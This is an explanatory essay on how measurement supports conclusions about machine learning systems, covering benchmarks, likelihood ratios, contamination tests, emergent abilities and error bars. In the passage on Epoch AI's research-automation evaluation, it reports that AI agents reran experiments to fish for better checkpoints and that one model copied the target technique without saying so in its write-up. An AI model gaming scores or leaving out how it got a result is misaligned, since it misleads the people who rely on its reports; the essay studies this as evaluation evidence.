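# The epistemic role of measurement in evaluating machine learning systems

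## What measuring a machine learning system means and why it is said to matter

Machine learning means building computer programs whose behaviour comes largely from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Since nobody wrote the rules, researchers can't look them up to find out what such a program will do. They measure it instead, which means extracting data from the system to answer a question about it. They may ask how often the program gets an answer right, why it fails on certain inputs, or what a change in its training did. Measurement has an epistemic role in the sense that it raises a question about knowledge, namely how far the extracted data support a conclusion.

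### A model with two parameters

One small example is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. In Google's *Linear regression*, part of a course for beginners, the task is to predict a car's fuel efficiency from its weight, using data on seven cars.

| Weight (thousand pounds) | 2.37 | 3.43 | 3.44 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 4.34 | 4.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 24 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

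A *model* is a rule that turns an input into a prediction. Here the rule is a straight line, ŷ = b + wx, where x is the car's weight and ŷ is the predicted miles per gallon. The numbers w and b are the model's *parameters*, and *training* is the search for values that fit the data. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters and a much more complicated rule, but people still choose the form of the rule, and training still determines the numbers.

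The search needs a figure for how badly the current line fits. A *loss function* supplies it. A common choice takes the gap between prediction and true value for each car, squares it, and averages the squares:

L(w, b) = (1/7) × Σ (b + w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The seven cars stay the same throughout training, so the loss varies only with the parameters, as the *Linear Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* points out. Training can therefore reduce the loss by adjusting the parameters.

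Both w and b start at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and the loss is 303.7. The *gradient* measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as each parameter increases. At this starting point it is −119.7 for w and −34.3 for b, so raising either number lowers the loss, and w has the stronger effect. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 1.20, b becomes 0.34, and the loss falls to 170.8. The procedure then recomputes the gradient at the new position and takes another step.

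For a linear model the loss has a single lowest point, and Google explains that gradient descent will find it, though the steps have to be small enough. Here the lowest point is at about w = −4.57 and b = 33.6, with a loss of 1.47, so each extra thousand pounds lowers the predicted fuel economy by about four and a half miles per gallon. The first step increased w, even though its best value is negative, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current point, and from zero the quickest way to reduce the error was to increase both w and b.

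The final loss measures only how well the line fits the cars used to train it. To learn how well the model does on other cars, a researcher keeps some data, called the *test set*, out of training and uses them only for scoring. When the output is a category instead of a quantity, the usual score is *accuracy*, the share of test cases that the model gets right.

### Measurement is wider than benchmarking

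Accuracy on a test set is one measurement among many. Another is the influence of a single training example, which can be worked out by hand for a model as small as the car model. Removing the lightest car and retraining changes the slope from −4.57 to −2.86, while removing the 3,500-pound car instead changes it only to −4.55. The conclusion about weight therefore depends in good part on one of the seven cars, and this can't be seen from the loss.

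One can also look inside a model. This is easy in the car model, because w has a plain meaning. A neural network is built from many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and a single parameter seldom means anything on its own. Researchers therefore compare networks by their representations, the patterns of numbers that a layer produces in response to inputs. Based on such comparisons, the Berkeley machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reports in a talk abstract, *The Science of Measurement in Machine Learning*, that networks of different depth appear to make similar computations in a similar order. This result depends on the definition of similarity, for which there are many candidates.

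Researchers also measure how networks vary across training runs. Training a neural network usually starts from random parameter values, and the loss has no single lowest point, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. This variation matters when comparing networks on individual cases. Suppose a small network gets 80 of 100 test cases right and a large one gets 85. The large network may have gained five cases and lost none, or gained fifteen and lost ten, and its accuracy is the same either way. Steinhardt reports that real models resemble the second case, with many individual predictions getting worse as models grow, even though overall accuracy rises. Comparing one pair of networks could not establish this, since any particular mistake might be an accident of one run. Researchers need to repeat the training to separate the effect of size from the noise, which he says often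 dominates such measurements.

A *benchmark* is something narrower, a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule, used to compare models. Steinhardt's *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, an essay that accompanied a call for grant proposals, objects to the ideas that datasets exist only to serve as benchmarks and that measurement always means using a dataset. Against the first idea, it cites a 2021 experiment by Power and colleagues, who generated artificial datasets and found that a network can suddenly learn to generalise correctly after a great many training steps, an effect now called grokking. The experiment was not a competition for the top score. Against the second, the essay lists measurements that go beyond recording a network's outputs for given inputs, such as visualising its features and checking what happens when one randomises parts of it or combines it with another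 network.

Steinhardt gives a practical reason for the distinction in a June 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*. People who publish a benchmark depend on others finding it interesting enough to compete on, while people who gather data to understand a phenomenon need only learn something from it. His example of a phenomenon is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Discovering them did not necessarily require new data, only a new way of querying models.

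### The benchmark and where it came from

Benchmarks dominate the field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

One example of a benchmark is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The learning problem is to identify which digit, from 0 to 9, a small greyscale image shows, and the metric is accuracy. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999, its error rates ranged from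 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network, or from 1,200 mistakes on the test set to 70. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

The split between training and test data partly determines what the score measures. MNIST's creators took their images from older government data, in which employees of the US Census Bureau had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. They mixed the two groups before splitting the data. If they had kept the original split, the score would have measured how well a model reads the handwriting of people unlike those it learned from.

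Scoring systems on shared data is older than MNIST. Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on character recognition, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice became the norm because of a funding problem. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had been one of the main funders of early artificial intelligence, and the field had promised far more than it delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall a 1966 student project that was supposed to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. By the mid-1980s, many agencies were reluctant to fund more research in the field.

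Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a solution. In a speech recognition programme that began in 1986, he had a neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), prepare shared datasets, and he judged success by performance on them. The linguist Mark Liberman later named this arrangement the *Common Task Framework*. It consists of a concrete learning problem, public data for building models, and scoring on data that the competitors have not seen.

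The bureau's notes show how much work it took to make two scores comparable. For the tests of March 1987, Pallett records in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and that Carnegie Mellon University reported results about a month later on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The teams had not agreed on scoring software either. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the official word list had one, which complicated the scoring. The bureau therefore wrote a standard scoring program. For the June 1988 tests, it chose a single set of 300 sentences from twelve speakers for all types of system. Eight of those speakers also appeared in other recordings that teams might have used for training, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded those eight. Other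 recordings were withheld for future tests.

Even then, the metric had faults. The program aligned a system's output with the correct sentence by minimising a total penalty. Because it penalised a missing word plus a surplus word more than one wrong word, it counted errors as wrong words wherever it could. A researcher named Hunt tested the effect by simulating a poor recogniser. The program reported that 0.16% of words were missing, when the true rate was 26.9%. It reported that 19.4% of words were correctly recognised, close to the true 19.0%. Pallett reports Hunt's advice to trust the percentage of words correctly recognised over the total error count.

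The framework let DARPA see progress from year to year, as it had wanted. It also changed how researchers worked. Barocas and colleagues quote the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who remembers that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A case for benchmarks has to rest largely on this record. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks but still concludes that they worked. He qualifies this for the image recognition research of the 2010s, where the ranking of models tended to hold from one dataset to another but their scores did not.

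### Why Steinhardt wants more of it

Steinhardt argues that machine learning has had success with one kind of measurement and neglected the rest. In the Imbue interview he calls test accuracy "a very limited metric" and draws a comparison with climate science. Scientists had temperature records long before heat waves and fires became regular. The records showed the trend while it was still easy to doubt, and when the extreme weather came they gave people a framework for connecting separate disasters. He would like reliable measures of properties such as robustness, which is how well a model copes with inputs unlike its training data. These would be tracked over time, with forecasts and some understanding of the underlying mechanism. In the essay he extends the argument to dangers that AI systems do not yet pose. He also argues that because few people want to build harmful AI, measuring harm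 clearly makes it easier to find resources to reduce it and puts pressure on those who do not care.

A second argument is that measurement can help settle disputes within the field. Papers had disagreed about what makes models more robust, and some had found that nothing does. Steinhardt and his colleagues collected three more benchmarks, which doubled the number and added changes of place and time. They then used the whole set to test seven hypotheses rather than to seek a new top score. In his talk, Steinhardt concludes from this line of work that few things help consistently, though pre-training (a first round of training on a large general body of data) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) help in many settings.

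He also appeals to history. He first started thinking about measurement when he read a book on the molecular biology of the 1940s to the 1970s and saw how much X-ray crystallography had changed the field. This technique uses the way a molecule's crystals scatter X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged.

These comparisons are suggestive, but they come from sciences where measurement is known to have proved useful. Temperature also has an agreed definition and unit, whereas robustness comes in many forms that may not improve together. Steinhardt concedes much of this, saying in the talk that forming a good measurement is itself hard and wondering in the interview whether the existing measures of robustness are the right ones. By 2026 the shortage he described had partly turned into a different problem. Truong and Koyejo write in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, that new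 benchmarks appear faster than anyone can characterise their measurement properties. They treat evaluation as inferring hidden properties, such as ability, from observed answers, and so draw on validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test score can support.

### Three claims

People who disagree about measurement can easily misunderstand each other. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a policy researcher who calls benchmarks broken because scores are almost no guide to whether a system is fit for a real setting, and a machine learning researcher who replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, since they have different uses of the scores in mind. Advocates of measurement make at least three separate claims for it.

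One reason given for measuring a machine learning system is that it provides evidence. Rival hypotheses about a system often predict different results, so a measurement can count against some of them and rule others out.

Another reason given for measuring a property is that developers can then train a model to improve its score, or select the models that score best.

The remaining claim is that if a researcher changes only one factor and measures the system before and after, the difference supports a conclusion about that factor's effect.

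## How a measurement tells rival explanations apart

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the two hypotheses assign it different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A high score therefore can't count in favour of an explanation until someone has worked out what score to expect under the others.

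### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, turns this principle into arithmetic. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, a page in an online mathematics guide, gives the example of a murder with two suspects. Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs White with probability 5%, so a stabbing gives a ratio of 5 in favour of Plum. A detective who had thought White twice as likely as Plum to be the killer should move from odds of 1 to 2 for Plum to odds of 5 to 2. A ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged.

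Only the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses matters. Both suspects would probably have chosen some other weapon, but this doesn't affect the comparison. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, if one result is a thousand times more probable than another under both hypotheses, the two results are equally strong evidence. So a result that would have been surprising if a hypothesis were false doesn't necessarily support that hypothesis, because it might have been just as surprising if the hypothesis were true.

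Multiplying the ratios from independent observations soon produces unwieldy numbers. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each ratio converts it to *bits*, which can be added instead. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits, and 1,024 is ten bits.

### Recall or method

A model might do well on mathematics problems because it solves them by a general method that would work on any problem of the same type, or because it recalls answers it saw in training.

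A researcher gives the model 50 problems from a public test. The method hypothesis predicts that it will get each one right with probability 90%. The recall hypothesis predicts 88%, since the problems and their answers have been online for years. The model gets 45 right. The likelihood ratio of method to recall is

(0.90 / 0.88)⁴⁵ × (0.10 / 0.12)⁵ ≈ 1.1

or about 0.14 bits. Someone who had given the method hypothesis a 20% chance, with recall as the only alternative, should raise this to about 21.6%. The score of 90% is impressive but has almost no bearing on the question. More problems of the same sort would help very slowly. Even if the method hypothesis is true, the researcher would need about 1,500 of them to expect a ratio of 20.

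A test is more useful when the rival hypotheses predict different results. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how to construct such a test for whether a model reasons or relies on memory. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that reasons should give a new answer, while one that relies on memory may repeat the old one. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a model that reasons should still be right, while one that relies on memory may fail.

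So the researcher writes 50 new variants of the problems, with different numbers. The method hypothesis now predicts 85% and the recall hypothesis 40%. The model gets 43 right, and the ratio is

(0.85 / 0.40)⁴³ × (0.15 / 0.60)⁷ ≈ 7,300,000,000

or about 33 bits. Each correct answer adds 1.09 bits and each wrong one subtracts 2. The number of questions is the same as before and the score is slightly lower, but the evidence is incomparably stronger, because the two predictions are 45 percentage points apart instead of two. Seven questions of this sort are enough to expect a ratio of 20.

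### Why seven billion is far too high

Nobody should conclude from 50 questions that the odds are billions to one. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions behind it are not.

Multiplying one factor per question assumes the questions are independent. Suppose the 50 variants are ten problems, each rewritten five times, and a model that can solve one version can solve all five. Then there are only ten independent results. A score of 43 out of 50 falls between eight and nine problems out of ten. The ratio is about 26 for eight problems and about 221 for nine.

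The figure of 40% also needs a defence, because the recall hypothesis alone predicts only that the score will fall. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite because it covers many precise hypotheses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some statisticians refuse to assign it a likelihood at all. If recall predicts 60% on the variants instead of 40%, the same 43 correct answers give a ratio of about 3,300. The predicted score depends heavily on what recall means. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorisation as reproducing a text the model has seen almost word for word, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. A model relying on recall in this sense might score well below 40%.

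The most serious omission is a third hypothesis, that the model has memorised recipes rather than answers. Such a model would put new numbers into a familiar solution and go wrong only when the numbers call for a different approach. If this hypothesis predicts 80% on the variants, the likelihood ratio of method to recipe is only 1.8, and someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give method about 64% and recipe about 36%. The ratio of seven billion between method and rote recall is still correct, given the assumed predictions. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, the relative odds among the hypotheses on a list are correct however much probability is left for others. But those odds give no reason to think that the list is complete.

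Some evidence suggests that the third hypothesis matters in practice. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with tasks of identical structure about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, so familiarity helps. But if models were simply copying remembered answers, their wrong answers would repeat the real-world fact, and they seldom did. The mechanism is still unknown.

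### A test with fresh competition problems

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind. They had a language model convert each benchmark problem into a template with blanks, a generator of valid values for the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. The program had to give the known answer for the original values, and could then label as many new variants as they wanted.

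The study tested 16 leading models on four sets of math problems. Two were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the other two were controls. GSM8K contains grade-school problems that have circulated very widely but are easy for current models. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME but much less used.

| Source | Original problems | Fresh variants | Change (points) |
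|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the variants of the AIME problems than on the originals. By itself, this drop fits two explanations equally well, that the models were familiar with the originals or that the rewriting made the problems harder. The controls favor familiarity. If the rewriting had made problems harder, scores should also have fallen on Beyond-AIME, which was rewritten in the same way, but they hardly changed. Scores should also have fallen about equally for both years of the AIME, since the edits were of similar size, but they fell twice as much on the 2024 problems, which had been in circulation for longer. The same pattern appeared when two other language models wrote the variants.

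Familiarity with particular problems therefore explains much of the drop, but models that merely recalled answers would score far below the 70% that remains. In both failures that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, the model carried over a feature of the original solution, such as a square grid, to a variant where it no longer applied. This looks more like misapplying a method than recalling an answer. A model may also do both. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation and genuine reasoning can coexist, which makes them hard to tell apart from final answers alone.

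Cheng and colleagues admit that only the developers, who hold the training data, could confirm that a model had seen a problem. As a further test, they propose comparing old problems with problems published after every model's training data ends. If familiarity is the cause, only the old problems should show a drop.

### When the models already know the answer

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, faced the same difficulty with a much more ambitious task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave each agent 3,000 hours on a GPU (the type of chip used for training) and no internet access.

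The original two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. A good result would have been strong evidence of invention, because they could not have produced it from memory. But Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch corrected for its slower training and excluded improvements that came from rerunning experiments, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

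GPT-6 Astra, one of several newer models released before Epoch had finished writing up the results, got the highest score, but its training data probably included the paper. Inventing such techniques or remembering this one would both improve a model's score, so the higher score gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. The record of the agent's work was more useful because it showed that Astra had searched the code it was given for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial copy of the technique, which its write-up didn't mention. A model that had come up with the idea itself would have had no reason to search for that name. Owen and Bye conclude that the score was mostly due to memorisation.

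The newer models apparently knew the technique, but their scores still failed to match it. This suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Owen and Bye also found that both original agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). With enough repeats, even a useless method will appear to improve the score, so the improvements the agents reported were little evidence that their methods worked.

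### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The scoring rule can also determine whether two hypotheses predict different results. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small language models but present in large ones, and could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. One explanation is that a model acquires something new at a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the models improve gradually and the metric makes the improvement look sudden.

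A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To illustrate their argument, suppose the correct answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p). The table shows how each measure changes as p rises in equal steps.

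| Chance that each token is right | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.2% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 59.0% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Progress looks steady when measured by the number of wrong tokens, but the share of fully correct answers barely changes at first and then appears to jump. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden, since a model that gets 0.2% of answers fully correct will usually score zero on 50 questions. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the reported result goes from 0 to 1 in one step.

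Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. On the addition task, performance jumped when they counted only exact answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also chose a metric that deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, which had no reputation for emergence.

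A jump in exact-match accuracy is thus roughly what one would expect whether the underlying change is gradual or sudden. Distinguishing the two requires a continuous metric, which gives partial credit. Researchers have since used such metrics, and some of the jumps still appeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at successive stages of training on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error on predicted probabilities) all began to improve at the same level of training loss.

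*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed for detecting emergence in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total change in score by a typical step between neighbouring models. In the survey's example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula gives 85 / 10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump.

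Most of the early studies trained one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the task and those that could not, and a continuous measure of error showed the same split. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which group each model falls into.

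Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed individual training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). On several simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing of this rise varied with the random start, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

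Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about changes with model size, while the 2024 study plots scores against training loss and Baherwani and colleagues plot them against time, so these replies don't simply refute the earlier work. An ability can appear suddenly in every run and still become gradually more common as models grow. As of November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers don't yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how a model works internally.

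### Testing the instrument along with the hypothesis

A hypothesis about a model predicts a score only together with other assumptions. The recall hypothesis's prediction of 40% assumed that the variants were new to the model, that the answer key was right, and that the scoring program could read the model's answers. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the assumptions may be wrong, and the score alone can't show which. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, the probability of a result always depends on the hypothesis together with background assumptions and the conditions of the experiment.

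Faulty benchmarks are common. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had reviewed another batch of benchmarks. Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Cheng and colleagues found signs of faults in GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both missed 2.12% of the original questions but only 0.76% of the rewritten ones. Many of the apparent errors on the originals may therefore have been errors in the questions or the answer key.

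A small doubt about the instrument can matter more than a large amount of data. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the variants had leaked into the training data of the model that got 43 of 50 right. If they had, the recall hypothesis would predict a score of 88%, as it did for the public test. That possibility lowers the ratio from seven billion to about 107. Adding questions would hardly help, since 430 correct answers out of 500 would raise the ratio only to about 200, so the researcher would do better to find out whether the variants leaked.

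The usual way to deal with underdetermination is to test the doubtful assumption separately. Cheng and colleagues asked experts with doctoral training to solve 220 of the competition-level problems without seeing the code behind them, and they accepted every one. This makes a faulty answer key a poor explanation for the drop on the AIME, though it doesn't remove every assumption.

### Wentworth's two laws

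The researcher John Wentworth thinks that such failures are the normal case. Wentworth (2022), in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, describes his time as a data scientist at a start-up, where he and his colleagues compared versions of a sign-up page to see which one more visitors completed. They thought they were learning what users cared about. Then he discovered that the server slowed down badly several times a day, and that this affected sign-ups far more than anything they had tested. Some of their largest effects came from changes that happened to hide the delay, such as swapping the order of two screens. And because every visitor during a slow period suffered at once, the visitors were not independent, so that many results which had looked significant were noise. (Wentworth says that he no longer remembers the real figures and made up the ones in the post.)

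From cases like this he draws what he calls the First Law of Experiment Design, which is the title of the post. He is especially critical of "one-bit experiments", which answer a single yes-or-no question. Bits here measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no question, whereas the 33 bits above measure the strength of evidence. He argues that the answer usually removes far less than one bit of uncertainty about the intended question, because the effect came about in some way the experimenter had not considered.

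He anticipates the objection that some experiments, like those in a physics class, clearly do measure what they should. He replies that people understand those situations so well that they can usually predict the outcome, and so they learn nothing. This goes too far, because one can know exactly what a vaccine trial measures without knowing whether the vaccine works. Even an experimenter who is 90% sure of the outcome gains 0.47 bits of information on average by checking. The sign-up story also supports his argument less than it seems to. The explanation was wrong, but apart from the faulty statistics, a comparison of two page orders can correctly show that one gets more sign-ups.

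Wentworth's remedy is his Second Law: "if you measure enough different stuff, you might figure out what you're actually measuring." A confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, can go unnoticed when researchers measure only two variables. With more variables, they can sometimes detect it from the pattern of correlations. He therefore recommends instruments that produce a lot of data, such as microscopes and server logs, and expects tools for looking inside neural networks to be similarly important.

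His main illustration is a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman. An experimenter wanted to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept going to the door where the food had been before. He made the doors look alike, and the rats still found the old one. He changed the smells, then covered the corridor so that they couldn't see the room, with the same result. Finally he worked out that they were recognising the sound of the floor, and he stopped them by setting the corridor in sand. The story strongly supports Wentworth's First Law. It gives weaker support to the remedy, because the experimenter solved the problem with a series of one-bit experiments, each of which eliminated one explanation, rather than with a large amount of data.

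One reviewer of the post objected that the more variables one measures, the more likely it is that some will correlate with the outcome by chance. For example, if twenty independent measurements are unrelated to the outcome, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%.

A further problem is that measurements of the same system are rarely independent. If n measurements are equally reliable and the errors in any two of them have correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of

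n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent measurements. For twenty benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind can never bring it above 1 / 0.3, or 3.3.

So the word "different" in the Second Law is essential. A researcher who doubts a model's score on one public mathematics test gains little from five more public tests, because the model may have seen all of them in training. Fresh variants, paraphrases and a record of the model's working can also mislead, but they are less likely to all mislead for the same reason.

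## From a test score to expected performance

A test score records how a model did on one set of questions. Anyone who plans to use the model cares how it will do on other questions, so most uses of a score involve generalizing from the test questions to new ones of the same kind. Statisticians understand this inference well and can calculate how much data it needs, but most of the problems come from its assumptions.

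### Two averages and three conditions

Take a test set of n cases, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. For a model f, let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets the case right. The *empirical error* is the average loss on the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *expected error* is the average loss over endlessly many new cases from the same source:

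R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a random case from that source, and E is the average over all such cases. *Expected performance* is the expected share of right answers, so an expected error of 20% means an expected accuracy of 80%.

A researcher can calculate the empirical error but can only estimate the expected error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of the expected error: the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the cases are drawn independently from one distribution; and there are enough cases. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For example, some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable, though the margin of error may become much wider.

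The single-distribution condition is often an idealisation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Such a population is easy to picture for handwritten digits, because the same people could have written more of them. It is much less clear what the rest of the population would look like if experts wrote a benchmark's questions one at a time. Even if all the conditions hold, the conclusion covers only the task that the test cases came from, so any claim about a broader ability needs a further argument.

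### How many questions it takes

If a model has expected accuracy p, its score will vary from one test set of n questions to another. The standard deviation of this variation is the *standard error*:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Researchers don't know p, so they use the observed score in its place. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the expected accuracy in about 95% of such tests. Here, that range is 77.5% to 82.5%. Because n is under a square root, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With 4,000 questions, the standard error is 0.63 points.

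Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 1,000 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and a three-point lead could easily be luck. Because both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the second model got 40 questions right that the first got wrong, and got 10 wrong that the first got right, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points and the lead is clear. This comparison is more precise because most of the variation came from the difficulty of the questions, which was the same for both models.

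Miller also gives a formula for planning a test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected and v is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With v = 1/9, detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions, and detecting a 1.5-point difference requires 3,876. (Miller derives 1/9 from an example in which the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would require 727 questions for a three-point difference.) HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, has only 164 problems. With v = 1/9, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected with it is about 7.3 points.

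### Related questions and varying answers

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is often wrong. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 points with a *clustered* one, which allows for the grouping. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the simple one.

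Language models add another source of variation because they usually choose each token partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently the next time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but it can't remove the uncertainty from having only a sample of questions. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Treating the four answers as if they came from four independent questions would overstate the precision.

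Miller advises against removing the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable token, unless one wants to study the model in that setting. Doing so removes the variation between answers to the same question but increases the variation between questions. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of a correct answer becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In Miller's example, the resulting variance is three times the minimum that repeated answers could reach.

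### When a test finds no failures

The formula for the standard error breaks down if a system never fails in testing, since it then gives an error of zero. An exact calculation is just as simple. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

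A system that people use five million times a day could fail 0.1% of the time, or 5,000 times a day, and still be consistent with this result. Showing with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day would take 15 million trials without a failure, which is as many uses as it gets in three days.

Likelihood ratios show the same thing. The clean result favours a system that never fails over one that fails once in a thousand uses by about 20 to 1, but over one that fails once in a million uses by only 1.003 to 1. It is therefore almost no evidence against failures that rare.

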